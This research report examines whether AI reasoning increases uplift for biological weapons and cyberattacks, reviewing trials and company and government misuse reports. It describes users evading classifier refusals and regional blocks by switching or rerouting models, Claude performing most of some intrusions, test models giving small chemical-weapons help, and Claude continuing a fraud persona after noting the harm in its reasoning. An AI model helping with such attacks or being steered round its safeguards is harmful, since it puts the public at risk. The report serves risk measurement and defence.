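Developers have mostly tested whether models help people write plans, which is much cheaper than having people carry them out in a laboratory. In early 2024, OpenAI compared written answers from people using GPT-4, a chat model, with answers from people using the internet alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND exercise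 from the same period also found no significant gain, though the models' refusals hampered some participants.

Later trials, with models that can reason, found more uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic saw notable uplift when novices used its Claude 4 models to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that experts using the model did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task as those using only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 biologists, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, those using models earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet group, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

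These trials don't establish that reasoning caused the change since 2024, because they used different tasks, graders and participants. The models also gained knowledge and the ability to search, and refusals varied. The contrast between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview therefore has the same weakness as the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, and it also involves two different groups of people.

Trials that compare one model with another are rarer. The trial of Kimi K3 and Beam shows that refusals can spoil such a comparison. OpenAI's six-expert study of o1 included no comparison.

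Chemistry and offensive security seem to have had no comparable trial in 2025 or 2026. Active Site says its method could be extended to chemical synthesis. The gap matters less in security, because cyber ranges can test an agent on a whole attack. A trial with human participants would still show whether models let unskilled people set up and direct such an agent.

### What it would take to isolate reasoning

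None of these trials randomly assigned people to use the same model either with or without reasoning. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) urges readers of AI safety tests to ask what a test measured and which claims that supports. The Active Site trial measured the effect of offering novices a choice of models, so it supports claims about access to mid-2025 models but almost none about what made those models useful.

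A trial of test-time reasoning would need at least three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a model whose thinking is off, and one with the same model's thinking on. Comparing the last two groups would measure what thinking adds, and the internet group would show how much of the total uplift comes from thinking. The software would have to lock the mode, because participants who could switch would probably turn thinking on for the hardest problems. The researchers would also have to use the same version of the model throughout, even if newer models came out. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial.

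The two model groups need to have equal refusal rates. Thinking can change how often a model refuses, so unequal rates could make thinking look useless or valuable for reasons unrelated to competence. Using harmless tasks would reduce this problem, and using a version of the model trained not to refuse would largely remove it.

Such a trial could also be better blinded than the existing ones. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no placebo for a language model, since people know whether they have one. But an interface could keep people from knowing whether the model is reasoning by hiding the chain of thought and delaying quick answers, so that both versions seemed equally slow. The delay might make people ask fewer questions, but it would do so in both groups.

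The hardest requirement is numbers. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from *p*₁ to *p*₂, using a one-sided test like Active Site's, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The examples below use starting rates close to those in the Active Site trial. The improvements are assumptions.

| Outcome | Assumed effect of thinking | People per group |
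|---|---|---|
| Completing all core tasks | 6% → 12% | about 280 |
| Growing cells | 55% → 69% | about 145 |
| Choosing the right DNA | 55% → 80% | about 40 |

Detecting even a doubling of the rate at which people finish the whole workflow would take more than three times as many people per group as Active Site had. METR (2026) puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million and reports that most of it was fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants have been recruited. But dividing the same 153 people among three groups would leave about 51 in each, too few to detect any but a very large effect on how many finish the workflow.

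A trial of that size would provide more information if researchers measured each stage separately. They could record whether participants chose the right materials, whether their written plan would work, whether they followed it, and whether the experiment succeeded. Fifty-one people per group would be enough to detect a 25-point gain in choosing the right DNA. If that gain disappeared by the end of the workflow, researchers could use the records to identify the stage where it was lost.

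METR also points out that a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the group given a model never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. If novices ask questions too vague to benefit from careful reasoning, reasoning will appear to add little, and the result could change as people learn to use the models. Researchers could test this by training half of each group thoroughly beforehand, but that would double the number of groups.

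Turning thinking off would still not show what reinforcement learning contributed. Measuring that would require comparing a chat model with a reasoning model built from the same base, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were. For the choice of DNA, this could be done without a laboratory, since about 80 novices, half using each model, could make the choice at a computer in a few sessions.

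## What reports of real misuse can show about reasoning

Trials measure what people can do with a model under set conditions. Evidence of how people have used models to cause harm comes from the companies that run the models and the agencies that respond to attacks. A company sees only its own users, so it can't observe people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It also chooses what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and said they were not typical.

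These reports also lack a comparison group. In its hacking cases, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. But nobody repeated the attacks without Claude, so its statements about uplift are the judgements of investigators who saw the logs.

### Five biology cases

As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its own models to develop biological weapons. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

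The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safety classifier (software that screens requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military links, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers were also building a way to pass requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped to edit some of the research.

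In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and deciding which experiments mattered most. The classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.

The third case is the clearest example of planning. A customer of a reselling service had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and fallback plans. The proposal was about weakening a virus, and the classifier did not block it. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude for computational work on venoms and toxins, which was mostly described as a search for medicines. One researcher told Claude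 to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in official progress reports.

Anthropic believes the five cases it published show state-linked researchers evading its access controls to do work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It did not conclude that Claude was about to help cause a biological attack. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it considers adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the five cases are not typical of how such researchers use Claude.

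Outside experts were cautious too. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said it was impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that armies also study disease to protect their own troops. Someone who hides their location might be trying to keep the work secret, or might just be a scientist who wants the best tools. A second expert, whom Gounder did not name, also thought the users could be legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but stressed that it had done both voluntarily.

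The cases provide little evidence about the main fear in this debate, which is that AI will lower the barrier for less skilled people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which respondents considered this the main danger. The users in Anthropic's cases were trained scientists, and at least some seem to have had laboratories and samples. They already had practical skills, the lack of which may have held back the novices in Active Site's trial. A better experimental design could help such people more than novices, because they can carry it out. But they might have produced much the same design without Claude, only more slowly.

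### No chemical case

Anthropic sorted its cases into seven kinds of harm, including conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. The cases closest to chemical weapons are the two involving toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Anthropic classed both as biology. The British and American government statements discussed below concern only cyberattacks.

A chemical example reported in February 2026 came from a test rather than real misuse. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would sometimes knowingly give small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer. This is evidence that the models were sometimes willing to help, but it doesn't show how competent they were.

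The lack of a published case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Until September 2026, no company had reported a biological case either, although the work behind several of the cases later reported had been going on for months.

### The rise in automated attacks

Security has far more incidents. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack. Security teams originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise largely to the spread of the frameworks, together with cheap, capable open models and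 illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses being attacked were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it also described "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, cost little to run and learn from failures immediately. Learning from failures is the advantage closest to troubleshooting.

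The statement included no count of attacks, and its timing is puzzling. When the agency launched its annual report three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Victims' reports may have taken weeks to arrive, or the two statements may have covered different things, because the attacks seen since September relied on old weaknesses.

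The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and a presidential order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI described a shift towards "largely automated" attacks and said that campaigns since at least October had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world. It listed fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs that an AI agent is at work.

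Much of this activity involves one free framework, ARTEX. The FBI's earlier alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), said that attackers had used it since at least August and that it let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Its developer took the original down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. The increase in attacks started about a month after criminals began using ARTEX, so the tool could explain much of the increase.

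Some cases involve previously unknown flaws rather than the familiar weaknesses the NCSC describes. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google said it had stopped criminals who were trying to use AI to exploit such a flaw in another company's product. Google gave few details about the attackers or the target. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to look for unknown flaws around the clock. Claude suggested where a flaw might be, wrote code to test the idea on the group's own copy of the product, and revised the code until it worked. This produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month.

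### How much of the work the model did

Developers sometimes estimate the model's share of an operation. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of an attempt to break into about 30 organisations, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The September 2026 report describes attacks that were even more automated, including one in which AI agents did nearly all the work and criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

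A share like this measures how much of the work the model did, not how much it improved the result. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled team 100 hours, and a model takes over 90 of them. The team can now attempt ten intrusions in the time that one used to take. That is a serious change, but the team could have carried out the first intrusion without the model. For an unskilled person who could not have done so, the same 90% would make the intrusion possible.

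Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it found. People also kept control of choosing targets and making money from the results. But the company argues that AI let individuals do what once took a team. Its best example is a lone activist who gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. Anthropic's judgement about what one person could have done unaided is plausible, but the activist's skill is unknown.

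### Can any case be credited to reasoning?

Anthropic names the models in some cases, but for the biology and hacking cases it does not say whether thinking was on or how much effort the user had selected. The NCSC and FBI described kinds of software but not the settings of the models inside it. So for each case we can only ask where reasoning might have helped and what else could explain the outcome.

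| Case | Where reasoning might have helped | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Poxvirus grant application | Making the hypothesis, design and fallback plans fit together | Recall of published work, fluent drafting, no refusal |
| Bird flu study | Choosing between experiments | The researcher's own expertise, thousands of exchanges |
| Venoms and toxins | Fixing faults in the analysis | Specialised software, few refusals |
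| November 2025 intrusions | Choosing the next step from the last result | Hacking tools, many targets |
| Search for unknown flaws | Forming and revising ideas about a fault | Quick feedback, a very large number of attempts |
| Attacks since September 2026 | Changing requests that failed | Free frameworks, cheap models, resold access |

The first biology case is missing because the classifier blocked the original request, and Anthropic did not say whether the other company's model answered such requests. The case does show that users changed models to avoid refusals. The bird flu researcher made a similar choice by accepting weaker models. If the users in both cases had cared only about competence, they would presumably have stayed with the strongest model they could access.

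Reasoning is most likely to have helped in the search for unknown flaws. The search requires ideas about what might be wrong, and the software quickly shows whether an idea works. Those are the conditions in which longer reasoning should help most. But the search also involved thousands of tool calls, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on Cybench suggest that cheap persistence can partly replace good judgement. Stolen access makes persistence even cheaper, as when the activist ran a campaign for a month on other people's accounts.

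The effect of reasoning is also hard to isolate because reasoning models are now so common. If 95% of would-be attackers use a reasoning model and reasoning makes no difference, about 95% of successful attacks will still involve one. To find an effect, an investigator would also need to know what share of failed attempts involved one, and hardly anyone reports failed attempts.

### Why the number of cases is a poor guide

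The number of published cases depends on three quantities:

reported cases = attempts × success rate × share detected and published

Of these quantities, only the success rate depends much on the model's competence, and it also depends on the target and the attacker's skill. The figures below are invented, but they show how easily changes in the other quantities can hide a change in competence or be mistaken for one.

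| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Share published | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Access becomes cheaper | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| Model becomes more competent | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| More competent model refuses most requests | 100 | 50% | 20% | 10 |

A tenfold rise in cases could come from cheaper access or from a better model, and the count could stay flat while models became ten times more competent. Case counts may already have missed a rise in competence. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and credits the safeguards on Mythos. Yet Mythos Preview was one of the first models to complete a simulated attack on a whole network, and two models have since solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The lack of recorded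 misuse therefore doesn't show that these models are bad at hacking.

The share of misuse that people detect can also change. The NCSC said that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to spot, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of attacks than when people worked by hand. Martin reports that the agency warned this may not last if developers design later frameworks for stealth. Reported attacks could then fall even as real attacks increased. Detection is harder in biology because a dangerous project can look just like a medical one.

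### What a record would need to contain

To credit an incident to reasoning, investigators would need to know the exact model, its reasoning setting, which steps it performed and which a person performed, and how the same work would have gone with less reasoning or none. The last is the hardest to establish, but a company with the logs could estimate it by rebuilding the target as a cyber range and running the same model on it repeatedly with reasoning on and off, using the same tools and token budget and with refusals removed. If the model succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with reasoning and 5 of 20 without, the gap would be 35 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, which would be reasonable evidence that reasoning mattered in that attack.

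The original attack should not count as one of the 20 runs. Investigators chose to study it because it worked, so including it would favour whichever mode the attacker had used. For a biology case, the company could have experts grade plans from both modes, preferably for a harmless project of similar difficulty, without telling them which mode produced each plan.

Anthropic has some of the records needed to tell whether Claude was reasoning when people misused it. In one fraud case, involving a network of fake dating profiles, investigators found that the harm to users was sometimes identified in Claude's reasoning before Claude continued in character. The company could also report whether Claude was reasoning in hacking and biology cases without revealing anything dangerous.

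Other records are unavailable. The platform in the first biology case used a service that did not retain users' data, and no company holds logs for an open model run on an attacker's own computer. Such models are one of the two sources of access that the NCSC blames for the recent rise. Investigators may still learn something from the attackers' equipment. The FBI has described scripts found on servers used in these attacks, and a framework's saved settings might show which model was used and how much reasoning it was set to do.
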